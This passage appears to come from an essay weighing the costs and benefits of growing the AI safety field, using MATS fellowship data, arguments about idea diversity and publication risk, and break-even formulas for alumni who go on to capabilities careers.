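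MATS could easily test Kidd's claim. Since 2023 it has asked fellows to write a research plan that explains which danger their project addresses and how the project would help. MATS alumni graded these plans in winter 2023–24. If the same graders marked old and new plans together without knowing the dates, MATS would learn whether fellows still understand the risk as well as they used to.

Motivation is harder to measure. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk out of 10, where 5 meant that a fellow might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. They gave 85% of fellows at least 6. Among fellows who scored 5 or less, 63% had a mentor at a frontier laboratory, compared with 27% of the rest. That fits the worry about status and pay, but the low-scoring group was only about eight people if mentors rated the same 56 fellows as on other questions.

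MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes three measures of whether summer 2026 applicants care about AI safety for the right reasons: how closely their ranking of AI risks matches a reference order, which courses and programmes they have taken, and how long they have been involved. Someone who mainly wants a prestigious job could do well on all three with some preparation.

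Kidd doubts that lower average quality would matter much. He argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high, forums can hide weak posts, and funders can slow the field's growth as a last resort. Even if the average fell, he expects the field would achieve more in total. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If 500 people who are 40% as good as existing researchers join a field of 1,000, average quality falls by a fifth, but total output rises by a fifth. The gain disappears if the newcomers take up a fifth or more of the existing researchers' time, for example by giving them more applications to assess and papers to read.

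One objection was that people who fail to get through these filters will stay, compete for money and attention, and try to look better than they are, making quality harder to judge. Neither Kidd nor the objector offered data on this. But Kidd relies heavily on filters, and those at MATS don't seem very good.

### Can growth narrow the range of ideas?

A field can grow quickly while most of its people work on a few ideas, especially if a handful of funders and mentors choose the newcomers. One winter, 52% of MATS presentations featured interpretability, while only 8% of fellows worked on the theory of how goal-directed agents behave and 3% on formal verification.

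In response, MATS planned an advisory board to help choose mentors, and it has since used a measure of research diversity when selecting them. A critic who works on AI policy thought MATS could go much further, since ERA, another fellowship, was giving two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. MATS replied that it was short of governance mentors.

The choice of mentors matters more now that MATS is larger. Three cohorts of 120 would bring in 360 fellows a year, compared with the 600 technical staff McAleese counted, although many of them will leave AI safety or already work in it.

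A varied list of topics can also hide a shared assumption. In The Cognitive Revolution interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd agreed that MATS is rather like an index fund, because it backs many different theories of how to reduce the risk. But he said that most of the field's money and people seem to be going into one broad strategy of building AI systems that speed up safety research more than they speed up AI development. Some researchers think this can never work, because any system good enough to help would already be dangerous. If they are right, projects on different topics could fail together.

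In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued more broadly that the most influential approach in existential-risk studies depends on values that few people share, including the hope of a technologically transformed future, and that more kinds of people should help decide which risks matter. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises the related concern that AI safety researchers, by building their own institutions outside universities, avoided academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

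MATS tries to stop fellows from simply adopting their mentors' views. It tells them to "download but don't defer", houses people from different research groups together, and has let several fellows change mentors. This may well help fellows question their mentors, but they meet only the range of views that MATS selected.

A better reply is that growth can bring in new ideas if the recruits come from elsewhere. Kidd points out that most clever people are outside AI safety, and he wants more prizes for new ideas and more programmes that help people develop their own research agendas. These would probably add more variety than another hundred places with existing mentors. However, if the prize judges come from the same small group, they may prefer ideas like their own.

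### When publishing research does harm

The usual example in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI systems do what people want. It later helped companies turn language models into popular chatbots, which attracted a lot of money to AI. Its defenders can reply that it also made the models less likely to give harmful answers, and that companies would probably have found something similar before long.

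Publication can be worthwhile even if it helps AI developers more than safety researchers. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after a fixed amount of development work. Then

*safety work done in time = development work needed × safety work per year / development work per year*

If 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on development, a method that saves safety researchers 10 working years annually raises safety work by 1%. If it also saves developers 50 working years, development speeds up by only 0.5%, so more safety work gets done in time. But this calculation treats all research as interchangeable. A paper that removed the only obstacle to a much more powerful system would do far more harm than one that saved developers the same number of hours on routine work.

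Biosecurity is different because one reader may be enough to cause a disaster. In 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments in which researchers had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Supporters of publication argued that health agencies needed the results to recognise dangerous strains in nature. The board accepted revised versions of both papers in 2012. Since researchers cannot take back a published paper, one option is to share such findings with a few agencies first and publish later.

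Having more researchers also means having more people who might wrongly decide to publish something dangerous. If five teams independently discover something dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish, there is a 23% chance that at least one will publish it. With 20 teams, the chance is 64%. Agreed rules on publication would reduce this danger, because no team would have to rely on its own judgement alone.

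Secrecy has costs too, as when Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from properly checking METR's estimate of how fast the company was moving.

### How many harmful careers would cancel the benefit?

In 2023 Kidd guessed that one more median MATS fellow in AI safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. He thought most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly affect the risk, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left. In a reply on Bergal's post, MATS put the number closer to 100 but did not consider 10 unreasonable.

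The formula for safety work can be used to check these guesses. With 1,000 people in safety and 10,000 in development, one more safety researcher raises safety work by 0.1%, and one more developer speeds up development by 0.01%. Ten more developers therefore cancel the effect of one more safety researcher. The four companies Glass.ai examined had about 28 other employees for each person in safety, although many of those employees were not developers.

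MATS graduates may be much better than the median developer, however. Let *d* be the number of median developers who cancel one safety career, and let *c* be the number of median developers that one graduate in AI development is worth. If *h* is the harmful share of the careers a programme causes, the harm cancels the benefit when

*h = d / (c + d)*

| One graduate in AI development is worth | *d* = 5 | *d* = 10 | *d* = 100 |
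|---|---|---|---|
| 1 median developer | 83% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 median developers | 33% | 50% | 91% |
| 50 median developers | 9% | 17% | 67% |

The formula applies only to careers that MATS caused, so MATS's overall ratio of eight safety jobs to one in capabilities isn't enough to calculate the harmful share. Suppose 96 people in a cohort of 120 go into safety and 12 into capabilities. If MATS raised each fellow's chance of a safety career by 7 percentage points, it caused about eight of the 96 safety careers. If it also caused one of the 12 capabilities careers, the harmful share is 11%, the same as the overall ratio would give and below the break-even point in eight of the nine cases. If it caused all 12, the share is 60%, above the break-even point in four of the nine cases.

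The low figure is more likely, because most fellows were already heading for careers in AI. MATS may also have drawn some people away from capabilities work, which would be a further benefit.

One extremely harmful career may not show up in an average. If one of the 446 alumni founded a company that sped up AI development as much as 1,000 median developers, it would cancel the benefit of 100 safety careers at *d* = 10, more than the 31 or so that MATS would have caused with an effect of 7 points. At *d* = 100, it would cancel the benefit of 10, and MATS would still have done more good than harm.

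One commenter on Kidd's post thought it was hard for a start-up to do that much damage, because so many people are already working to advance AI, but made an exception for a new frontier company about the size of Mistral, a French AI developer. Programmes could reduce this danger by looking more closely at founders who ask them for money or introductions. They could also check whether alumni who work in AI development had already planned to when they applied, which would help to show how many were going there anyway.
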